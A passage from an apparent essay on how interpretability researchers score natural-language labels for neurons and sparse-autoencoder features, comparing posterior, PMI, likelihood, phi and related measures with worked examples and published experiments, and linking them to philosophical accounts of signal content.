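A labelling method from 2022 has a setting that moves it from the posterior to PMI. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced the method, called MILAN, for neurons in networks that process or generate images. It works as follows:

1. Collect the 15 images that activate the neuron most, and mark the regions where its activation is above the 99th percentile. Call this set of regions E.
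2. Use a captioning model to estimate p(d|E), the probability that a person would describe these regions with the words *d*.
3. Use a language model to estimate p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron at all.
4. Search for descriptions with a high p(d|E), keep 50, and choose the one with the highest value of log p(d|E) − λ × log p(d), where λ is 0.2.

Both models learned from descriptions that people had written. Three people each described the regions for about 20,000 neurons, taken from seven networks.

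If λ is 0, the formula ranks descriptions by the posterior, and if λ is 1, it is PMI. To see what happens in between, we can put the main example's frequencies into the formula, with P(h|e) for p(d|E) and P(h) for p(d). The scores in bits are:

| Candidate | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 2.25 |
| mammal | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 3.91 |
| dog | −0.32 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 5.32 |
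| poodle | −3.47 | −2.48 | −1.48 | 6.49 |

The top labels in the four columns are "animal", "mammal", "dog" and "poodle". As λ increases, the top label changes from "animal" to "mammal" at about 0.04, to "dog" at 0.11 and to "poodle" at 0.73. A λ of 0.2 therefore gives "dog", the label most people would probably want here, but information theory gives no reason to choose that value. The paper introduced λ because plain PMI penalised common words such as "the" and produced awkward phrases.

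We can also write the formula as λ × PMI + (1 − λ) × log P(h|e). With λ at 0.2, overall support (log P(h|e)) gets four times the weight of incremental support (PMI). Unless λ is 1, the score, like F1, has no fixed neutral value.

The calculation with frequencies leaves out that MILAN's p(d) is how often people *use* a description, which can be very different from how often the thing described occurs. People who see a picture of a dog nearly always write "dog" or something more specific, and hardly ever "animal", even though "animal" would be true. So p("animal"|E) could be 10% for a feature even if 95% of the pictures that activate it show animals. The probabilities of all possible descriptions also add up to 1, so a higher probability for "dog" leaves less for "animal", whereas a picture of a dog counts towards the frequencies of both. Ranking by p(d|E) alone might therefore already select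 "dog".

Usage can also separate labels that are true of exactly the same pictures, such as "dog" and "canine", which frequencies alone can't tell apart. Suppose the regions raise the probability that someone writes "dog" from 2% to 60%, and "canine" from 0.01% to 1%. PMI selects "canine", because 100-fold is more than 30-fold, while a λ of 0.2 selects "dog". MILAN's score is thus partly about the network and partly about how people talk. That may be an advantage for a label that people have to read, but it makes the score weaker evidence about what the neuron represents. (The paper also compares PMI with the posterior experimentally, which the next section takes up.)

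### Log-likelihood scores that rate the text

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a score that looks like PMI but does a different job. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied features from a small language model, including one that is active on Arabic script and another on DNA sequences. To check them, they needed an automatic way to tell whether a piece of text *s* belongs to a context such as DNA. They used:

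log [P(s|context) / P(s)]

For DNA, the score treats each letter as a random choice among A, C, G and T, so a six-letter string has a probability of 1 in 4,096. Multiplying the frequencies of the string's tokens gives an estimate of P(s), its overall probability. If P(s) is 1 in 10 million, the string is about 2,400 times as probable under the DNA hypothesis, and the score is well above zero.

The paper calls this score a log-likelihood ratio, but its denominator is the probability of the text in the whole dataset, so it corresponds to log R, not log L. More importantly, the score doesn't include the feature's activity. It helps decide which pieces of text count as DNA, or in our terms where *h* is true, so it can't rank "DNA" against other labels for the feature.

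For that comparison, Bricken and colleagues looked at specificity (the posterior), sensitivity (the likelihood) and the Pearson correlation. They put most weight on specificity because they wanted to rule out features that respond to several unrelated things. The correlation between the Arabic feature's activity and the Arabic score was 0.74. The correlation was only 0.38 for a feature that is active on base64, a way of writing data as text. They attribute this mostly to the base64 score being too broad, since it also counted hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. A low correlation can therefore come from a poor test for *h* rather than a poor label.

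Paulo and colleagues' *surprisal* score also starts from the probability of a text. It uses a log-ratio to measure how much more probable a passage is under a language model given the label than given a fixed stand-in. A label's score depends on how well this log-ratio separates active from inactive passages, so using a log-ratio doesn't make the method rank labels by PMI.

Their *intervention* score does put the label's own probability inside the logarithm. They boost the feature, let the network generate text, and measure how much more probable the label is under a model given this text than given the network's ordinary output. The score has the form of PMI, but it measures the feature's effect on the network's output. One of their features makes the network produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the inputs that activate it.

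### Scores used in 2025 and 2026

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), two systems dominate the automatic scoring of feature labels. The first is *simulation* scoring, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. A language model reads the label and predicts the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The second is Paulo and colleagues' software. For its *detection* score, the scoring model only has to identify which whole passages activate the feature, and the scoring costs about 150 times less than simulation.

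Simulation scoring resembles phi, which selects "dog" for the main example. But researchers often calculate it on a sample in which half the examples are strong activations and half are random, so a feature that is active 1% of the time is active on about half the sample. If we randomly sample equal numbers of active and inactive pictures from the main example, phi becomes 0.85 for mammal, 0.80 for dog, 0.77 for animal and 0.22 for poodle. The selected label changes from "dog" to "mammal" because the sample has too few mammal pictures on which the feature is inactive to lower the score for "mammal" below the score for "dog".

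Detection scoring has the same tendency. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports detection scores as an AUC, the probability that a random active passage gets a higher rating than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. If the scoring model outputs yes exactly when the label is true, the AUC is (1 + S) / 2, regardless of the proportion of active to inactive passages. In the main example, that gives 0.92 for mammal, 0.89 for dog, 0.88 for animal and 0.55 for poodle. The first three are hard to tell apart with a small test, because only 5% of the inactive pictures show a mammal and a random 50 of them would include about two or three.

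Small tests also make the scores unstable. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same text, the ten features with the highest detection scores did not reliably overlap with the original ten.

*Fuzzing* is a version of detection for single tokens. The scoring model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues note that a label can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection if it names the right tokens but leaves out the contexts in which they activate the feature. The same label can therefore stand for two different propositions *h*, one about tokens and one about passages.

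The translation into measures also assumes that the score depends on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The activating passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which therefore falls on the ninth token. A rule that checks only whether that token is marked, without reading any label, does better on these tests than the language models. The models rarely followed this cue in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer.

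Some scores use only inputs that activate the feature. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly, describes the feature and grades it on a fixed scale. A model used this way can estimate the posterior from the passages, but it has to rely on general knowledge for the base rate.

Other scores use new inputs generated from the label. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) use an image generator to make pictures that match the label, then compare the neuron's activations on these pictures with those on a control set. They report the AUC and a mean activation difference. If the control set is the same for every label and activations are on or off, both scores rank labels by the likelihood, and therefore in the same order as R. Both give "poodle" a higher score than "dog", unless the generator draws mostly poodles for "dog". *SAEExplainer*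 (2026) uses a similar test for language models, with generated texts that should activate the feature and neutral texts that shouldn't.

*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test in neuroscience, using networks trained to predict the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. For each neuron, a language model wrote a description from captions of the 15 most and 15 least activating images. In visual area V4, images generated from the descriptions drove 96.1% of the modelled neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. This is strong evidence that what the descriptions mention is enough to activate the neurons, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are broad enough, because a description of poodles would also pass this test for a neuron that responds to all dogs.

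### How the threshold changes the label

With on-or-off activations, every score also depends on the activation threshold, which affects both the posterior and the likelihood. Suppose we set three thresholds for the main example's feature:

| Active inputs | Poodles | Other dogs | Other mammals | Other animals | No animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,700 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
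| 1,000 | 90 | 710 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 60 | 36 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The measures then select these labels:

| Active inputs | Posterior | D | λ = 0.2 | phi | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | animal | animal | animal | mammal | mammal | poodle |
| 1,000 | animal | mammal | dog | dog | dog | poodle |
| 100 | animal | dog | poodle | poodle | poodle | poodle |

Raising the threshold so that only 100 inputs count as active, instead of 1,000, changes D's label from "mammal" to "dog". Switching from D to L at the original threshold has the same effect. So two researchers who use the same measure with different thresholds can disagree as much as two who use different measures. The posterior and R avoid this here only because the posterior gives the broadest candidate at both thresholds and R gives the narrowest.

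The choice of examples similarly affects the proposed labels. Paulo and colleagues found that a language model shown only the strongest activations tends to write specific labels that fail to cover the rest of the feature's activity. Examples from across the range can lead to labels that are too broad. By using only the top 15 images, MILAN in effect sets a very high threshold before scoring begins.

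The Arabic feature shows how much the threshold can matter in a real network. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data and 81% of those on which the feature is active at all. Among tokens with an activation above 5, it makes up 98%. From these figures we can calculate the measures:

| Threshold | Posterior | D | R | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 620 | 3,300 |
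| above 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 750 | 38,000 |

D and R rise by about a fifth, while L becomes more than eleven times as large. A claim about how strongly the feature indicates Arabic therefore needs to include a threshold, especially if it uses L.

Researchers set thresholds in different ways. Features from sparse autoencoders are exactly zero on most inputs, so zero is a natural threshold, but it counts even the weakest activations, and the Arabic feature's weakest activations were on Arabic only 25% of the time. *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses a threshold to decide which passages count as active, then scores a label by how often a language model's guesses agree with that classification. For neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues count a fixed share of inputs as active, such as the top 5%, and choose the share for each score by trying it on a few neurons. A fixed share can lower a good label's score. If 5%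 of inputs count as active and only 2% show dogs, the posterior for "dog" can't exceed 40%, even for a neuron whose strongest activations are all on dogs.

Averaging over many thresholds avoids the need to choose one. The *purity* score that van der Ben and colleagues test is an average precision. In its simplest form, this is the average of the posteriors at thresholds set to the activation of each input that fits the label. If the feature is unrelated to the label, the average is close to the label's base rate, about 0.2 for "animal" and 0.001 for "poodle". Broad labels therefore start with an advantage, as they do under the posterior at any single threshold.

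## Experiments that change the score and keep the network fixed

The feature labeled "animal", "mammal", "dog" or "poodle", depending on the measure, is an invented example. Researchers have made the same comparison on trained networks by scoring one set of activations in several ways.

### Is it a butterfly detector?

In the 2010s, several groups looked for neurons that stand for whole objects in networks that classify photographs, and they disagreed about whether there are any. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, suspected that the groups' different measures were part of the reason. They tested about 5,200 hidden neurons in AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, on 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. They compared these measures, among others:

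- *Precision* takes the 60 photographs that activate a neuron most and gives the largest share that belongs to one category. It is the posterior at a very high threshold. An earlier group had counted any neuron above 0.75 as an object detector.
- *CCMAS* is the mean activation on a category minus the mean on everything else, divided by the sum of the two means. With on-or-off activations, it equals (L − 1) / (L + 1).
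- *Maximum informedness* is the highest N that a neuron reaches for any category at any threshold.
- *Recall with perfect precision* is the likelihood at the lowest threshold where every active photograph still belongs to the category.

In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons tested had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across all layers, the highest recall with perfect precision was 0.08. CCMAS can be high for a rare category even when the category remains unlikely given the activation. With on-or-off activations, CCMAS exceeds 0.9 when L exceeds 19, but for a category with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an L of 19 raises the probability to only 1.9%.

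One neuron responds to monarch butterflies, which appear in 1,241 of the photographs. The figures that Gale and colleagues give for it at two thresholds also allow a rough calculation of phi:

| Threshold | Posterior | Likelihood | N | phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 strongest activations | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| highest N | about 0.01 | at least 0.82 | 0.82 | about 0.1 |

With a precision of 0.98, this neuron easily counts as a butterfly detector by the earlier group's standard. But its 60 strongest activations include only 59 of the butterflies, and at the threshold that catches most of them, about 99% of the photographs that activate the neuron don't show butterflies. N alone doesn't reveal this problem, since 0.82 sounds like a good score.

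Gale and colleagues conclude that networks like AlexNet have no object detectors in their hidden layers, and that people had wrongly identified some by relying on precision and CCMAS. High IoU scores were no more reliable. Of three neurons with the highest IoU for "bus" in newer networks, none reached a precision of 0.75, and one had a precision of 0.

They also say that how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector is a question of terminology. One standard they consider requires a threshold with more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so that the likelihood and the posterior are both above one half. At its original threshold, the feature in the main example doesn't meet this standard for any of its four labels. At the higher threshold, which leaves only 100 active inputs, it becomes a poodle detector, with a likelihood and a posterior of 0.6 each.

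### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

To decide which scores are misleading, one needs cases where the right answer is known. Oikarinen and colleagues start from a label that fits a neuron, make it worse on purpose, and check whether the score falls. They do this in two ways:

- In the *missing-labels test*, they take a random half of the inputs where the label is true and mark it false there. The label is now too narrow.
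- In the *extra-labels test*, they mark the label true of random other inputs until it covers twice as many as before. The label is now too broad.

A fall in the score counts only if it is larger than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both tests use neurons from networks that classify objects, places and birds, directions trained to detect the birds' features, and the output neurons of two language models. They also use simulated ideal neurons, which are active on exactly the inputs where the label is true. A score passes if it falls more than 90% of the time in each test, on average, for both real and simulated neurons.

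This table shows how often nine of the 18 scores fell for real neurons:

| Score | Ranks labels as | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| recall | the posterior | 98.7% | 0% |
| precision | R | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| balanced accuracy | D | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| inverse balanced accuracy | N | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| mean activation difference | N | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| weighted PMI | depends on λ | 95.9% | 58.8% |
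| accuracy | no relevance measure | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | no relevance measure | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| correlation | phi | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five scores pass: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

The missing-labels test is the problem of irrelevant conditions turned into an experiment. Keeping a random half of the dogs is like changing "dog" to "dog, at an even position". The likelihood stays the same except for chance differences between the two halves, so precision falls for roughly half of the neurons and rises for the others. The extra-labels test does the same with an irrelevant "or". In the main example, the two tests would change the measures as follows:

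| Measure | dog | half the dogs | dogs and 2,000 random others |
|---|---|---|---|
| posterior | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.804 |
| D | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| R | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| L | 196 | 66 | 99 |
| Z | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| N | 0.398 | 0.394 | 0.199 |
| phi | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Removing a random half of the dogs leaves P(e|h) unchanged and raises P(e|not-h). Adding random inputs leaves P(e|not-h) unchanged and lowers P(e|h). The tests therefore check the two principles that Festa and Cevolani considered separately, which say that doing better on one of these probabilities and equally well on the other is enough to score higher. R violates the first principle and Z the second, while D, L, N and phi satisfy both in this example. L isn't among the 18 scores.

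### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy rank labels as D and N do, but they fail because the drop in score is too small when the label is rare. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the inputs where the label is true. Doubling the label then lowers D by the label's original base rate, which is 0.1 for a label that is true of 10% of inputs but only 0.001 for one that is true of 0.1%. Halving the label lowers N by about half the base rate. Phi falls from 1 to about 0.7 in both tests, however rare the label is.

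Oikarinen and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their simulated neurons. When the neuron was active on 10% of inputs, nearly every score distinguished the correct label from the doubled one. As activity became rarer, the drop in balanced accuracy between the correct label and the doubled one shrank towards zero, while the drops in F1 and correlation didn't. This matters for sparse autoencoders, whose features are inactive on most inputs.

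But a measure can rank the correct label above the altered one and still fail this test, because the drop in score is too small. Each object category in their picture dataset has a base rate of 0.1%, so doubling the number of inputs that an ideal neuron's label covers lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.0005, half of what the test requires. In one of their checks, balanced accuracy failed for every category neuron when the extra inputs were random, but passed for 64.5% of them when the extra inputs came from real broader categories, plausibly because many of these add three or more categories at once, which is enough to produce the required drop. When they lowered the required drop from 0.001 to 0.0001 in another check, balanced accuracy's pass rate on extra labels rose from 23% to 99.8%.

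D usually scores the correct label above a randomly broadened one, but a few mislabelled inputs could reverse the order. Stretching the top of D's scale would increase the margin without changing how D ranks the labels. Requiring the score to drop by a certain amount therefore tests its numerical form as well as its ranking. The stronger objection to D is that it ranks "mammal" above "dog" in the main example.

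Averages also hide differences between networks. F1 fell for more than 90% of neurons on average, but for only 57% of the output neurons in a network that classifies places. Weighted PMI is even less consistent. On extra labels, it fell for all hidden neurons in two networks and for no neurons in three other settings. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that weighted PMI can pass in principle but fails when λ, the weight on rarity, is too small.

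A short calculation with MILAN's formula supports this. For an ideal feature, doubling the label leaves the posterior at 1 and doubles the base rate, so the score falls by λ bits. Halving the label halves both, so the score falls by 1 − λ bits. Every λ between 0 and 1 therefore ranks the correct label above both altered ones, and the tests give little help in choosing between them. Yet the choice matters, since changing λ was enough to change the main example's label. (At λ = 0.5, with on-or-off activations, the formula ranks labels exactly as cosine similarity does.)

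### Neurons whose concept is known

Random changes to a label are artificial, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons with a known job, such as the output neuron for a category. They scored every neuron with every candidate label and checked whether the correct pairs came out on top. A result of 1 means that every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one, while guessing gives a result near 0. The first column averages ten settings. The other two come from a single classifier, first with only its 1,000 object categories and then with broader categories added:

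| Score | Average | Object categories | Broader ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| F1 | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| inverse balanced accuracy | 0.809 | 0.999 | 0.861 |
| precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| weighted PMI | 0.800 | 0.999 | 0.757 |
| balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.999 | 0.746 |
| recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 |

The middle column is what we would expect from the result about equal base rates. Each object category has the same number of pictures, and each neuron counts as active on the same share of pictures, so only the overlap between neuron and label can vary. All the on-or-off scores rise with this overlap, so they did equally well. When labels such as "dog" and "animal" are both candidates, the choice of score matters, and recall nearly always picks the wrong label.

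Correlation did best on average, but part of its lead probably comes from using the full range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues say that reducing activations to on or off throws away useful information. Among the on-or-off scores, F1 and the scores that rank labels the same way as N, R and D are within 0.02 of each other on average. The results are good evidence against using the posterior alone, but they don't help much in choosing among the rest. Output neurons may also differ from hidden ones, which training doesn't assign to any category.

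### What sampling does to correlation

Correlation passes these tests when it is computed on a fair sample of the data, but fails on the even mix of strongly activating and random inputs that simulation scores often use. With 25 inputs of each kind, correlation fell for only 60.3% of neurons in the extra-labels test, compared with 99.9% on a fair sample. On neurons with known concepts, its average dropped from 0.877 to 0.661, slightly below recall's.

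One reason is that the sample changes the base rates by underrepresenting inactive pictures, which get nearly all the extra labels. In the main example, if the sample has equal numbers of active and inactive pictures, doubling the number of "dog" labels lowers phi only from 0.80 to 0.78. In the full dataset, phi falls from 0.56 to 0.39.

The random half is also very small, at 25 inputs. For an ideal feature that is active on 1% of inputs, each random input has a 1% chance of carrying an extra label, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. If none does, the score can't fall. The score fell in 22.6% of Oikarinen and colleagues' simulations at this level of activity. For a feature active on 0.1% of inputs, the calculation gives 2.5%, and the simulations gave 2.7%.

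Oikarinen and colleagues note that weighting each sampled input to undo the oversampling can correct the first problem. Weights can't recover extra labels that the sample missed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tests better ways of choosing pictures for people to label, and finds that importance sampling, guided by another model's estimates of where a concept appears, comes closest to the correlation for the full dataset. This sampling could help with both problems, since it can select inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron.

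Such samples can even reward predictions that ignore the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examines OpenAI's files for 400 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Each file lists the most activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five passages had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which had read the labels. Shuffling the labels can check for this problem. On passages cut at random from ordinary text, one commercial model's correlation was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the score on those passages did depend on what the labels said.

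### PMI against the posterior in MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* compares two rules for choosing a neuron's label more directly. It uses the same captioning model for both, and selects descriptions either by weighted PMI or by their probability given the pictures. It then measures how similar the wording is to descriptions that people wrote for the same neurons:

| Network and training data | Weighted PMI | Posterior | Between people |
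|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, places | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| ResNet, objects | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| ResNet, places | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Weighted PMI did better on all four networks, though by only 0.01 on the last. This suggests that some weight on rarity helps, but the experiment doesn't test whether full PMI would be better or worse. With λ at 0.2, the formula is still much closer to the posterior than to PMI, and it only reorders 50 descriptions that already had a high posterior. The result therefore gives less support for PMI as the objective than the paper claims.

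Agreement with human annotators is also an uncertain standard. They saw only the 15 pictures that activated each neuron most, so they couldn't know whether a description also fitted thousands of pictures that left the neuron inactive. They often described the same neuron differently, as the last column shows. Oikarinen and colleagues object to this kind of evaluation because it assumes that each neuron has a single correct description. The MILAN paper treats the comparison mainly as a sanity check.

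### Scores for sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoder features have no known function, so researchers usually test whether different scores agree with each other. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three kinds of autoencoder on a small language model, using the same data and labelling procedure for each. Two of the kinds differed by 0.44 standard deviations in their simulation scores, by 0.10 in purity and by 0.01 in fuzzing. Across all the pairs, the kind that did better on one score didn't always do better on another. Changing the score could therefore change which autoencoder looks more interpretable.

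For simulation scores on this model, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance, and the kind of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Some of the disagreement between scores may therefore be noise rather than a difference in what they measure.

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) found that scores conflicted for ordinary neurons in a larger language model. They compared 1,000 randomly chosen neurons with the 10% of them that had the highest simulation scores. The top group responded barely better to its labels, and its purity (the posterior averaged over many thresholds) was lower. Puri and colleagues say simulation tends to favour broad labels, which fits the failure of top-and-random correlation on extra labels. But broad labels should raise purity, so breadth can't explain the whole result. Puri and colleagues attribute the result to the labelling model, whose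 training had rewarded high simulation scores.

A label can also fit a feature well and still fail to distinguish it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that 101 features in one collection shared the label "plural nouns". A detection score doesn't penalise this, because each feature is scored separately. The paper proposes finding the features whose activity is most similar and checking whether the label helps tell them apart. This resembles the second comparison in Usher's theory, where a state must indicate its content better than any other state does. Usher's condition is stricter, since it would allow at most one of the 101 features to represent plural nouns.

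### From a good score to content

Oikarinen and colleagues don't claim that a feature represents whatever its activity correlates with most, even though correlation passes both tests and does best on neurons with known concepts. They present the tests as necessary conditions for a reliable score, and their results show why passing isn't sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, but its result on known concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when they added 1 to every activation of a set of bird neurons. Adding 1 didn't change which birds activated the neurons most.

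Inferring content from scores also requires assuming what makes a label correct. For the simulated neurons, the correct label is true of exactly the inputs that activate the neuron, so the neuron can never misrepresent an input. For output neurons, the correct label is the category that training assigned to them, so mistakes are possible. For hidden neurons, nobody knows the correct label, so Oikarinen and colleagues used the label with the highest IoU, which favors IoU and F1 in the tests on hidden neurons.

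Philosophers who think that a state can regularly misrepresent would reject the assumption made for simulated neurons. Usher's vulnerable animal, with its many false alarms, shows what is at stake:

| Candidate *h* | Posterior | R | F1 | phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hawk | 0.18 | 18.4 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| harmless movement | 0.82 | 4.1 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| hawk or harmless movement | 1 | 4.8 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

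F1 and phi, which pass the tests, give the state the content "hawk or harmless movement", so the animal never makes a mistake. R, which fails the missing-labels test, gives "hawk". The extra-labels test misses this difference because it adds inputs at random, and adding random occasions to "hawk" lowers phi. The disjunction problem comes from nonrandom additions, such as distant foxes or harmless movements, which are candidates because they trigger the state.

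Oikarinen and colleagues would probably accept the broader label. They treat a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts as standing for all of them joined by "or", and they consider a label that names only one too specific. They can also reply that, in their account, a label only needs to tell people which inputs activate a neuron strongly and which don't, and "hawk or harmless movement" does that better than "hawk".

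This reply seems right, and it also justifies correlation in a way the tests don't. The square of phi is the share of the variance in activity explained by the best linear prediction from the label. That share is 19% for "hawk or harmless movement" and 16% for "hawk". Anyone who wants to minimize squared error when predicting activity should therefore rank labels by phi. A different measure of error can lead to a different score. If predictions are probabilities and the penalty is the negative log of the probability assigned to the outcome, the right score is Shannon's averaged mutual information, which also ranks the broader label first here.

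But a label that only predicts when a feature is active gives no basis for calling any of that activity a mistake. A researcher who says that a dog feature misfires on wolves needs some other reason to think that it stands for dogs. Predicting when a feature is active also doesn't show what the network does with it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that removing features chosen by their estimated effect on a language model's output changed the output more than removing features chosen by correlation.

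## Accounts of content that do not need a single measure

An account of content can avoid relying on one measure of support in at least three ways. It can keep the whole list of probabilities, let a signal's function determine its content, or choose a measure to suit each purpose.

### Reporting the whole profile

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms identifies a signal's informational content with a list of its PMI values, one for each possible state of the world. Suppose four states are equally probable and a signal leaves only the second one possible. Its content is ⟨−∞, 2, −∞, −∞⟩, because the probability of the second state doubles twice, from 1/4 to 1, and the others fall to zero. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) list the posterior probabilities instead, which gives ⟨0, 1, 0, 0⟩. A signal that changes no probabilities still has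 a list of posteriors, so they stipulate that such a signal has no informational content.

Scarantino objects that Skyrms's list contains only numbers, so signals about entirely different states could have the same content, although naming the states would fix that. Scarantino also objects that the list leaves out the posteriors, which a receiver needs in order to know what the world is probably like. Scarantino's list gives both the change in probability and the posterior for every state, in line with Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that "there is probably no need to choose one view".

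The second gap matters for calculating the other measures. The list ⟨1, 0, −1⟩ for three states fits both a signal that raises the probability of the first state from 10% to 20% and one that raises it from 30% to 60%. D is 0.1 and L is 2.25 for the first signal, while D is 0.3 and L is 3.5 for the second.

Base rates and posteriors together remove this ambiguity. D is their difference, R is their ratio, and L is the ratio of the corresponding odds. For the main example's feature and its five basic states, the first two columns are enough to calculate the rest:

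| State | Base rate | Posterior | D | PMI (bits) | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.089 | 6.49 | 99 |
| other dog | 0.019 | 0.71 | 0.691 | 5.22 | 126 |
| other mammal | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.32 | 2.7 |
| other animal | 0.14 | 0.05 | −0.09 | −1.49 | 0.32 |
| no animal | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.75 | −4.00 | 0.013 |

The states don't overlap, so their base rates and posteriors can be added. "Dog", for example, has a base rate of 0.001 + 0.019 = 0.02 and a posterior of 0.09 + 0.71 = 0.80. The five base rates and five posteriors are therefore enough to calculate D, R and L for all 30 combinations of the states. S, N and phi also require P(e), the feature's overall rate of activity. Readers who have all eleven numbers and prefer a different measure can calculate it without the original data.

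### When is a profile false?

A profile gives no condition under which the signal would be false. Skyrms tries to supply one by deriving a propositional content from the profile, namely that one of the states the signal hasn't ruled out obtains. In the four-state case, the content is that the second state obtains.

Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that no signal can be false under this rule. A false signal would have to occur in a state that it rules out. A signal rules out a state when the state's posterior probability given the signal is 0. Since Skyrms treats probabilities as frequencies, this means the signal never occurs in that state. The rule also makes most contents trivial. Our feature is active on some pictures of every kind in the table, so its propositional content is that the picture either shows an animal or doesn't.

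Ignoring states with a low posterior requires a cutoff, and it is hard to find a sensible one. A cutoff of 0.06 leaves "mammal", but raising it to 0.095 leaves "other dog or other mammal", so the feature would be in error on pictures of poodles, which activate it most reliably. Birch instead rejects such cutoffs because using them means giving up Dretske's principles about conjunctions and chains of signals.

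Birch's own solution uses the information a signal *would* carry if the signalling system were perfect. In a game that biologists use to study begging, a sender is either needy or healthy, and a donor decides whether to help. In some versions, the population settles into a pattern where needy senders always signal and healthy ones sometimes do, so the signal rules out neither state. But in the most similar version with a stable one-to-one match between signals and states, only needy senders signal. Birch takes the content from that version, so the signal means that the sender is needy, and it is false when a healthy sender uses it.

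This would also make the choice of measure unimportant among the listed states, because in a one-to-one match a signal raises the probability of only one of them. But everything then depends on the list. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. If leopards and cheetahs are separate states, the call can be false, whereas if the list has a single entry for large cats, it is true both times. Birch calls this the partition problem and offers no solution. The most similar perfect system may also be hard to identify, especially for a feature inside a network, where nobody has described what a perfect version would look like. (Skyrms and Barrett (2018), in *Propositional Content in Signals*, have since offered an evolutionary account in which propositional content emerges once signalling settles into a pattern.)

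A defender of profiles can reply that content doesn't have to be simply true or false. Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, considers a brain state whose content is a distribution of speeds, with a mean of 100 degrees per second and a standard deviation of 10. If objects start to move at 95 degrees per second on average, with a standard deviation of 15, behaviour that relies on the state will go wrong more often, and the distance between the two distributions should help explain how often. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, suggests that Skyrms's list could be wrong in a similar way if the frequencies that fixed a signal's content have since changed.

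Shea adds that one can also grade how accurate the content is on a single occasion. On one common measure of distance, the error depends only on the posterior of the actual state, and equals −log₂ P(h|e). For our feature, that is 0.49 bits for a dog that isn't a poodle, 3.32 bits for another mammal and 3.47 bits for a poodle, so the content would be slightly less accurate for a poodle than for a cat. If we instead measure how much the signal improved on the base rates, the score is the PMI, which is much higher for poodles than for other mammals (6.49 bits against 1.32). Grading errors therefore requires choosing between the posterior and PMI again.

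A profile also doesn't replace the claim that a feature encodes dogs, because someone searching through millions of features needs short labels and a rule for choosing them. A researcher can keep the label "dog" and print three numbers beside it: dogs make up 2% of the pictures and 80% of the active ones, and the feature is active on 1% of all pictures. Readers can then see how broad the label is and calculate any measure, but they still won't know whether the feature's activity on a wolf is a mistake.

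### Letting function choose

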